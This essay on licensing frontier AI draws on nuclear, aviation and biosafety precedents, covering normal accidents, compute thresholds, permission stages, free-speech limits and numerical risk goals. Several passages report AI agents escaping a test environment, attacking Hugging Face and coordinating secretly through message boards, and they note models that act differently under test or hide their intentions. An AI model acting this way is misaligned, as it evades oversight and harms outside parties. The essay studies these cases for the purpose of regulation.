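We have only a weak theory of how AI systems fail, which affects almost every rule that requires proof. Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor core gives off after it shuts down and how soon that heat will boil away the cooling water. They can also calculate the load that breaks a wing, then bend a real one to check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses two engineering standards to show what such knowledge makes possible. The aircraft software standard requires the same inputs to produce the same outputs, and the nuclear plant standard requires safety systems to act within tight time margins. An AI agent may do the same task differently on two attempts, and nobody can reliably predict from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation.

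*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof of safety, is practically impossible for AI agents, and calls for a workable standard of approximate safety. Licences do not require such proofs. The US Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors in the 1960s without a usable estimate of how likely a major accident was, and compensated with thick walls, distance from cities and wide safety margins. Until the science improves, an AI regulator would likewise have to rely heavily on limiting what a model can reach, because it could not reliably predict what the model will do.

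Whether a model can be copied determines when a regulator can still act. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closes an unsafe reactor, the reactor stays closed, but if someone finds a dangerous ability in a model after a company has published its weights, an order to withdraw the model does not remove the copies. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a user can also cheaply remove the developer's built-in refusals by training the model a little further. A licence therefore has to come before the weights leave the developer's control. Later intervention still works if customers can use the model only through the company's servers.

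Finally, reactors and airliners do not look for ways around their safety equipment, but AI agents can do so during a task, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. Aviation regulators have had to worry about manufacturers gaming a test, but never about the aircraft doing it. *Pandora's Toolbox* warns that developers who treat a safety score as the real goal are likely, in the long run, to produce agents that hide their intentions better.

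### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

The most systematic survey of the nuclear comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

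The first is the early history of the technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Its lessons are mostly discouraging. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb. One author concludes that AI developers cannot count on a long secret lead to finish their safety work in. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

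The second area is security strategy, where scholars borrow ideas such as deterrence. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rival powers would deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure needed to build it. The third area is international institutions and agreements. Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most stress its limits, above all the difficulty of verifying what software does.

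The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, and Hatz calls the work on it "quite optimistic". This research covers nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. It recommends that developers show in advance that risks stay below set levels, that a single expert body oversee them, and that companies report incidents. According to this research, a country can adapt methods that already work elsewhere to AI.

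The difference in mood makes sense because a national regulator does not need a rival power's consent and has the legal power to enter a company's offices. The proposals in the other areas often depend on trust between states, which has been rare in nuclear history.

Still, the optimism is weaker evidence than it looks. Hatz describes this group of studies as relatively new, and the methods they recommend have been shown to work on reactors and aircraft, not on frontier models. Her selection may also bias the result slightly, since the 43 would not include a scholar who concluded that nothing carries over and so recommended nothing.

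Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear technology against critics who list differences between the two. She argues that nuclear history can supply concepts, show what will not work and make ambitious proposals respectable, even if AI is not much like a nuclear bomb. That is right for research, but a legislature that wants to copy a particular rule needs a stricter comparison, because the rule will fail if AI lacks the feature it depends on.

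### Objections to the bomb and objections to the power plant

Much published criticism of "the nuclear analogy" is about weapons, but people cite it to argue against licensing, where much of it does not apply.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely on a fairly clear line between civilian and military work. Klyman and Piliero explain that power plants need neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium extracted from used fuel, so a country can agree to produce neither and still have nuclear electricity. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero add that private firms dominate AI development. By their figures, companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two.

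AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its strategic position at once, even if the weapon is old and crude. The value of AI rises by degrees, so there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. The article also argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, but smugglers have moved chips to China, competitors may catch up, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware.

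Klyman and Piliero take the opposite view on that last point, regarding the dependence on scarce chips as the one important similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. The disagreement matters a great deal for export controls, which fail if enough chips leak, but less for domestic licensing. A regulator can find the companies that run enormous data centres on its own territory without tracking every chip in the world, which is one reason legislators define frontier models by computing power. But developers will become much harder to find if they learn to build equally dangerous models with far less hardware.

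Neither essay rejects safety regulation. Klyman and Piliero want developers of advanced AI to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, and suggest that a system capable of a massive cyberattack could face standards like those for gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties. The AI Frontiers article proposes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models. The FDA must approve a new medicine before it goes on sale, so someone who rejects the bomb comparison can consistently support advance regulation. However, the article does not go as far as recommending a licence for frontier models, and mostly recommends that existing institutions deal with AI in their own fields.

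The comparison with nuclear power plants faces a different objection. A reactor has one job, and its regulator can define an accident in advance, whereas a general-purpose model may write software and answer medical questions for users its developer doesn't know. The risk also depends on the setting, so a licence based on the model alone would miss much of it. This objection counts against a single certificate of safety for every use, but much less against a licence that covers a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe, because those are worth checking however the model is used.

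Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer with experience of nuclear systems, raised two further objections in Time magazine in 2023. She argued that comparisons with nuclear catastrophe draw attention to hypothetical extinction and away from the harm that AI systems already do. She also argued that people who invoke nuclear regulation rarely accept what it involves. It requires evidence that individual components are safe, down to the software, whereas AI developers mainly test the finished model.

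Her point about present harms is a good reason not to let a frontier regime crowd out other laws, but it does not show that one is unnecessary. Her point about components is harder to answer. A company that asks for nuclear-style regulation should expect questions about its training data, software and monitoring tools, and it may not have good answers. If it does not, the comparison implies stricter requirements than many of its supporters in the industry intend.

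Even a regulator with the right powers may lack the people to use them. David Victor, who sits on an advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, argues in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (L.A. Times, 2026) that the institute's mutual inspections worked because the industry supplied its best experts. He adds that ignorant reviewers can be worse than none. AI companies will be reluctant to lend key staff to a body that inspects their rivals, though Victor thinks enough worried engineers would join if the pay were good. The threat of government action keeps self-regulation honest in other industries, but he doubts that Washington can still make that threat credibly.

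### Normal accidents and high reliability

At Three Mile Island, several small faults combined in a way the operators could not handle, so checking every component would not have been enough. The accident led the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems, however carefully people run them, will sooner or later have small failures that combine into a large one. These systems have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that a fault in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

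Perrow wrote in 2011 that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no amount of effort can make them safe. Where a system could take another form, he recommended dividing it into modules with few connections between them, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others.

*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) uses the term "normal accident" more narrowly than is common, reserving it for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system still fails. By that standard, Perrow excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management. A year earlier, he had cited Fukushima while arguing that normal accidents are inevitable, but its operator, TEPCO, had since admitted ignoring warnings. Whether an accident counts as normal therefore depends on what investigators learn about the people in charge, so an early classification can be wrong.

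*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recounts how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other high reliability theorists studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. The philosopher Daniel Little's *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises what these researchers thought such organisations had in common. Leaders put safety first and say so consistently. Several independent people or systems check important decisions, and those closest to a problem have the authority to respond. Staff train constantly, imagine failures and study near misses.

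In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both theories. They argue that the supposedly reliable organisations were not running the kind of system that worried Perrow. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can postpone landings in bad weather. The reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The Space Shuttle was a much harder case, and NASA flew it with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems in over 4,000 critical components.

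Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding backups. Backups can indeed cause accidents. The partial meltdown at the Lake Erie reactor began when a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke loose and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. They can even limit the damage from causes they have not identified, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. This position is the most useful of the three for a regulator because it identifies specific changes that address the problems Perrow described.

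### What the theories predict for companies running many AI agents

Large groups of AI agents fit Perrow's description well. They pass work to one another quickly, and their developers cannot foresee every interaction. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how an error can spread when agents reuse each other's intermediate results, and how agents can settle too early on the same wrong answer. Such failures can occur even if each agent behaves well on its own.

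If Perrow is right, even careful companies will have serious incidents, and will have them more often as they connect more agents to more tools. Extra monitoring agents will catch some errors and introduce others. Jackson (2026) similarly warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life with AI. The policy that follows from Perrow's view is to keep groups of agents small and separate, and not to run those that could cause a catastrophe.

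High reliability theory predicts that companies with similar agents will have very different safety records. A company that investigates odd behaviour early, lets junior staff stop a run and rewards people for reporting bad news should have fewer accidents than a careless competitor and improve over time. On this view, a regulator should examine the organisation as closely as the model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that audits of organisational safety are not common in AI.

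AI companies may find it hard to become high-reliability organisations, because they lack the nearly complete technical knowledge that the carrier crews had and they compete to release new products. Their backups may also be less independent than they seem, since several copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes building the principles of high-reliability organisations into AI agents, so that each agent checks for failures, but acknowledges that this requires more capable agents. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They conclude that a company can complete every safety process and still cause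 a catastrophe. These three cases cannot show how often that happens, because the comparison leaves out organisations that had the same habits but better luck.

In the Hugging Face incident, the obvious test case, around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and used the same channel to coordinate the attack, according to *Pandora's Toolbox*. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an August 2026 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released the worm to measure the size of the network, but a bug made it spread to some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The shock led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. The essay suggests welcoming incidents like OpenAI's for the same reason, but that is reasonable only as long as the early accidents are small.

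Others dispute the label. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating. If they find that managers ignored warnings or skipped obvious precautions, the incident will not meet Perrow's test, just as Fukushima did not, and ordinary inspection might have prevented it.

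In the incident, OpenAI's agents also set up their own connections by communicating secretly through message boards, a difficulty that none of these theorists had to face. Air traffic control stays loosely coupled because aircraft do not rearrange the sectors, but a company that separates its agents on paper would have to keep checking that they remain separate while they work.

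## Choosing which activities need permission, and at what stage

A law that required permission only to release a model would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them internally. Every licensing law has to specify which activities require permission, since that determines which companies the regulator hears from. It also has to specify how far the work may go before the developer must ask, because the later the regulator is asked, the less it can prevent.

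### Amounts, lists and new designs

A reactor of any size needs a licence in the United States, but the rules for nuclear material get stricter as the amount grows. The NRC's toughest security rules start at 5,000 grams on a scale that gives extra weight to plutonium and uranium-233, because a bomb needs less of them:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium counts toward the threshold only if it is enriched to at least 20 percent. A laboratory with 3,000 grams of uranium-235 and 800 grams of plutonium is exactly at the threshold. Quantity is a good trigger because the danger depends physically on the amount of material, and a few grams are not enough for a nuclear explosion.

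Quantity is a poor trigger for regulating pathogens, since a few cells can grow into any amount. US law relies instead on a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, bought plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In response, Congress told the health department in 1996 to list the most dangerous agents and control their transfer. From 1997 laboratories had to register if they shipped or received these agents, but not if they only kept stocks they already had. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the government had no full record of who held the bacterium. Congress responded in 2002 by extending registration to possession and use, and by requiring security checks on people with access.

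A list also has to name the danger in advance. The CDC added the rebuilt 1918 influenza virus in October 2005, the same month Tumpey and colleagues published their work on it. It did not add the SARS virus, which spread around the world in 2003, until 2012.

In aviation, a new design triggers the need for permission, so the dispute is over what counts as new. The FAA requires a new type certificate only if a change is so extensive that the whole aircraft needs examining again. Otherwise the manufacturer can amend an old certificate, and unchanged parts may follow older rules. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. The aircraft had larger engines in a different position and new software to compensate for their effect on handling. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

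AI companies update their models far more often than Boeing updates the 737, so an AI law would need a similar boundary. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, typically uses less than 1 percent of that computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Most modifications will therefore fall far below that threshold, including those that stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

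### The computing threshold

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These thresholds triggered duties to report and assess risks, but neither measure required developers to get a licence.

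*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments chose computation as an indirect measure. Regulating dangerous abilities would make more sense, but developers often discover those only after training, or even after release, whereas they know how much computation they plan to use before they start. A high threshold also exempts almost everyone, because only a handful of companies can afford a training run that large, and only once or twice a year.

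Nobody has a scientific basis for the exact compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and leave room for licensing or monitoring below it, and a fourth sets only a prohibition threshold. The prohibition thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of 1,000.

A model from April 2026 shows how far capability can come apart from computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its V4 Pro that month. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. A standard estimate of training computation is

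6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of one, and a parameter is one of the model's weights. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. That gives

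6 × (49 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24

This is less than a tenth of the American threshold. It is too close to the European threshold of 10^25 to tell whether the model exceeds it, because the model would cross that threshold at 34 trillion tokens and the estimate excludes the later stages of training.

DeepSeek's next model is a clearer example of how a model can escape the compute threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model's September base version matches the base version of V4 Pro while using at most 16 billion parameters per token. It would need about 104 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, more than three times the 32 trillion that DeepSeek reports as a minimum for V4 Pro.

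A US licensing requirement would not have stopped DeepSeek, which is in China. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, and an American company could use them to stay below the threshold for needing a licence.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European and American thresholds both leave this out. It concludes that training computation is still useful for picking out models to examine more closely, but cannot be the whole regime. Belfield's argument assumes that more computation will keep driving progress, and he accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

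### Capability, cost and company size

If measured capability determined which models need a licence, the outcome would depend on who chose the tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it was about eight months behind the frontier. It solved 32 percent of a set of hard hacking challenges, compared with 71 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company would have reason to quote the stronger results to customers and the weaker ones to a regulator deciding whether it needed a licence.

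If the law covered only models at the current frontier, V4 Pro would escape on CAISI's figures. A fixed level of ability, such as GPT-5's, would catch it, though too late to matter: CAISI published its results on 1 May, when anyone could already download the weights. (How dangerous a model has to be before the law should stop it is a separate question from who must submit to testing.)

Development cost is easier to explain to legislators. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. If DeepSeek had rented chips at $2 an hour each, and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, V4 Pro's main training run would have cost roughly $13 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments, which might cost several times as much. A law that uses this trigger has to say which costs count, which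 gives companies a strong incentive to move spending into the ones that don't. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed sum buys a more capable model each year.

The remaining option is to regulate companies above a certain size. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and does not publish its revenue. A company with a rich owner can train a very capable model before it has sold anything, so a revenue test may miss it.

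The blogger Reddy nevertheless prefers regulating companies, arguing that nuclear law targets licensed operators rather than components, and that AI law should likewise target companies rather than rely on computing thresholds. But an NRC licence covers a particular plant as well as its operator, who cannot use it to run another. There is still a good case for including the company, because its security, its monitoring and its handling of bad news affect every model it builds, and it cannot escape the law by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Selecting companies by what they spend on AI research, rather than what they earn, would cover a developer with little revenue but a rich owner, though not one that had learned to do the work cheaply.

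Every trigger therefore misses some models, so regulators should use a crude one early and a better one later. They can first use computation or research spending to decide which companies to watch, because a company knows both before it has a model. They can then use capability tests to decide which models need permission. They also need the power to designate individual models that the triggers miss. The European Commission can do this for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its abilities or number of users warrant it. The drawback is that smaller companies cannot be sure in advance that the rules will not apply to them.

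### When other industries ask for permission

Nuclear regulators traditionally give permission twice. A company submits a preliminary safety analysis to get a construction permit, then a final one to get an operating licence. It can therefore spend billions building a plant that never opens. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required evacuation plans, and the county refused to take part in one. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had not begun commercial operation. The same year the NRC introduced a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction. Southern Nuclear later used this licence at Vogtle.

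In biology, the stage at which scientists need permission depends on the hazard. Under the National Institutes of Health guidelines, scientists may start some low-risk experiments on the day they notify their biosafety committee. For most work with pathogens, they must wait for the committee's approval. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat the infections it causes, also require approval from the NIH itself.

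The FAA will not approve an untested aircraft design, but the manufacturer cannot finish testing without flying. The FAA therefore allows test flights under an experimental airworthiness certificate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes the conditions. The manufacturer tells the FAA the purpose of the flights, roughly how many it needs and where they will take place. It may fly only for that purpose and within that area, and it must avoid densely populated places.

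These permissions correspond roughly to stages in the life of an AI model:

| Stage | Closest precedents | What a regulator could examine | What it would be too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Construction permit; committee approval of an experiment | Security, test plans, predicted abilities | Nothing, but there is no model to test |
| Before internal deployment | Experimental airworthiness certificate; select agent registration | The trained model, in restricted tests | Theft or escape during training |
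| Before release through the company's servers | Type certificate; operating licence | Test results and the record of internal use | Harm from internal use |
| Before publishing the weights | None that is close | The same, and how the model behaves once users remove its safeguards | The same; afterwards nobody can recall the copies |

### Permission to train

Belfield would first require companies to notify the government of frontier training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. He thinks this would add little work because companies already plan such expensive runs carefully.

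A training permit relies on prediction, which works far less well for AI models than for reactors. A regulator could decide more reliably by checking whether thieves could steal the weights, whether the training computers are cut off from the internet, and when the company will pause to test. It could also set conditions, such as a halt to training if the half-trained model does better than the company forecast.

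An early permit also helps with the problem that Shoreham illustrates, because regulators find it easier to refuse a plan than a finished product.

### Permission to use a model inside the company

Internal deployment, in which a company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly, is the easiest stage to overlook. A developer usually uses its best model internally first, often for its own research, and may never release it. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that such a model could covertly sabotage the research it assists, or give a small group enormous power without anyone outside knowing.

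In several industries where a company can use a hazardous product before selling it, US regulators step in well before the product reaches the market. A laboratory must register with the health department before it possesses a select agent, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A manufacturer testing a new chemical on a limited market must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state the maximum amount it will make and number of people it will expose. Field tests of a new pesticide need a permit from the same agency.

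So there is precedent for regulating a product before anyone can buy it, though the rules vary in strictness. A company researching small quantities of a new chemical has to assess the risks and warn the people who handle it, but it does not need permission. Pesticide tests on up to 10 acres of land generally do not need permission either.

Stix and colleagues put aviation and nuclear power in an appendix because they think these industries fit AI less well. They were looking for harms that are severe, spread far and fast, and are hard to undo, and an accident with a test reactor or an experimental aircraft usually stays more local than a toxic chemical in the air or water. This is a fair objection to copying precautions that rely on distance, such as keeping test flights away from cities, but it does not affect when permission should be required. Both industries follow the same pattern on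 timing, and even a research reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence.

The experimental certificate is the most useful precedent for this stage because it allows limited use to gather evidence. A permit for internal deployment could name the tasks, the number of staff and the networks that a model may reach, and the company would have to apply again before going further. It is hard to say where testing ends and use begins, since an engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug is arguably doing both. One workable line would be the point at which a model can change the company's own code or help train its successor without a person approving each step, because a fault could then spread. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies at about the same point.

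The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Stix and colleagues argue that this could include a developer's internal use of its own model, though they present this as one possible reading. One of the Act's introductory recitals appears to exempt systems made solely for scientific research, but they argue that a recital cannot override a binding article.

The paper's recommendations are milder than the precedents it surveys. It recommends that companies set up an internal team to test each model and a board to decide whether staff may use it, and it leaves government intervention outside its scope. But a biosafety committee's authority over select agents is in addition to government registration. The survey supports a legal permit better than it supports a purely voluntary arrangement.

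### Whether a licence restricts speech

In the United States, a developer could argue in court that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. Language models produce text, and their developers write software, which many of them publish along with the weights.

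Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a licensing law could survive this First Amendment challenge. They consider a model's training algorithms, weights and output separately. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them in a readable programming language and discuss them with one another. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and courts sided with him because he was using the code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher argue that weights are different because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. The text that a model writes is probably protected as the speech of the person using it.

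Even if a court disagreed about the weights, the law could still stand. Courts accept some licensing of speech if it comes with four safeguards:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- The agency decides promptly.
- The applicant can appeal to a court.
- The government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

The law would also have to pass one of two tests. If it regulates what a model can do, regardless of the ideas it expresses, the government must show that the law substantially serves an important interest. If it targets particular content, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, the interest must be compelling and the restriction narrow. Mark and Scher think the government could meet the stricter test for biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for designated terrorist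 groups without proof that an attack was coming. They are less sure that a judge would accept loss of control as a justification, because it may seem too abstract.

Opponents reasonably answer some of this by arguing that function and expression are much harder to separate in a language model than in a skyscraper. A city can regulate a skyscraper's lift shafts without touching the architecture, but a language model's function is expression. Mandatory safety training can also change how a model talks about subjects unrelated to safety. Mark and Scher acknowledge both points, but reply that such side effects are not the purpose of the law, and that courts have repeatedly upheld rules on software, including software that helps people make untraceable guns, because of what the software does. However, the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and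 Scher also both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, so their assessment of the law's chances is a sympathetic one.

The permits most open to the free-speech objection are those to publish weights or offer a model to the public, because the developer can say it is communicating with an audience. The objection is weaker against a permit to train, which mostly regulates what a company does with its computers. Mark and Scher do not discuss a separate permit for internal deployment, but it ought to be easier to defend than a permit for release, since the company is not trying to publish anything. A ban on publishing AI research would be the hardest to defend. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and in 1971 it failed to show that for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

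The safeguards would also constrain how Congress sets up a regulator. An agency that took almost four years over an application, as the NRC did with Vogtle, would struggle to show that it decides promptly. An agency that refused models case by case while it worked out its standards, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors for eleven years, would risk a lawsuit. Congress can leave the technical tests for later, but the grounds for refusing a release would have to be public before the agency refused one.

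## Setting limits as risk numbers and capability thresholds

A regulator that must publish its grounds for refusing a release first has to decide how much danger it will accept. Nuclear and aviation regulators set a numerical limit on how likely an accident may be, given how much harm it would do. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability. A company whose model reaches one is supposed to add safeguards or stop. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing it against the benefits, whereas AI developers largely govern themselves using loosely defined conditions.

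### A thousandth of everyday risk

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public, but Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to define the term. The agency relied on cautious engineering and never stated how much risk remained. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, describes several attempts to be more explicit. In 1973 AEC staff proposed that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the committee of outside experts that advises the NRC suggested the same figure for an accident about as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After Three Mile Island the committee pressed for official goals, and in 1980 it drafted a set to start the discussion.

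The draft set two numbers for each risk, a ceiling and a stricter goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more electricity than a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed a ceiling of 10 deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount, and a goal of fewer than two. The draft also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths.

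The NRC tried out a simpler set of goals from 1983 and adopted the final version in August 1986. It had two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

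If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, a nuclear plant may add at most 5 deaths per 10 million people. If cancer kills 2 in every 1,000, the plant may add at most 2 deaths per million.

The commissioners chose the figure of 0.1 percent by judgment rather than calculation. Many people in the industry wanted 1 percent, but the commissioners thought 0.1 percent was low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern". An advantage of the method is that people can understand it without knowing anything about reactors, because it compares a new risk with risks they already live with.

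It also leaves out harm other than death. Nobody died promptly from radiation at Fukushima, so an accident that drove more than 150,000 people from their homes would barely count against the first objective. An AI limit that counted only deaths would have the same defect, since a cyberattack could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage without killing many people.

### One core damage accident every 25 years

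Nobody can measure a risk of 5 in 10 million directly, so the NRC also chose a measure tied more closely to the reactor itself. This was core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the fuel in the core. The 1983 trial goals included a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a large-scale core melt. The commissioners dropped that limit from the 1986 statement, then endorsed a core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 in June 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark".

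That sounds rare for one plant, but the world has more than 400 power reactors. For a fleet of 400,

400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 accidents a year

or one every 25 years. The actual record is somewhat worse. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, which at 1 in 10,000 should have produced two core damage accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with five damaged cores between them.

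Three accidents are too few to show that the true rate exceeds the benchmark. If accidents happened at random at a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of three or more by now. Counting each of the three melted cores at Fukushima separately brings the total to five, and the chance of five or more would have been only about 5 percent. But the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they hardly count as separate accidents. The total also depends on whether it includes partial melts at small or early reactors, such as the one on Lake Erie. And the benchmark is American, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed. Nearly 70 years of commercial nuclear power is enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 500, but not to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 5,000.

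In 1990 the NRC's commissioners decided that estimates of accident risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, illustrates the problem with Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants that share a design and an owner. The calculated accident risk at Watts Bar was originally about 13 times that at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, it was twice as high.

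Plants therefore still had to follow ordinary engineering rules, and the NRC used the goals to judge whether those rules were strict enough overall. The 1986 statement was not a regulation, as the NRC notes, but it influenced how the agency decided whether to impose new requirements on existing plants. If a proposed change would substantially reduce core damage frequency, the staff then asked whether the improvement justified its cost.

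The NRC also found it hard to keep its numbers consistent. The 1986 statement proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it. Any definition they tried would have made the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to serve, a mismatch they could notice only because they had those objectives to compare it with. They gave up in 1993.

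### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known limit in aviation safety is that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this limit to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. At the time, there was about one severe accident per million flight hours. Officials estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, so they set a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together.

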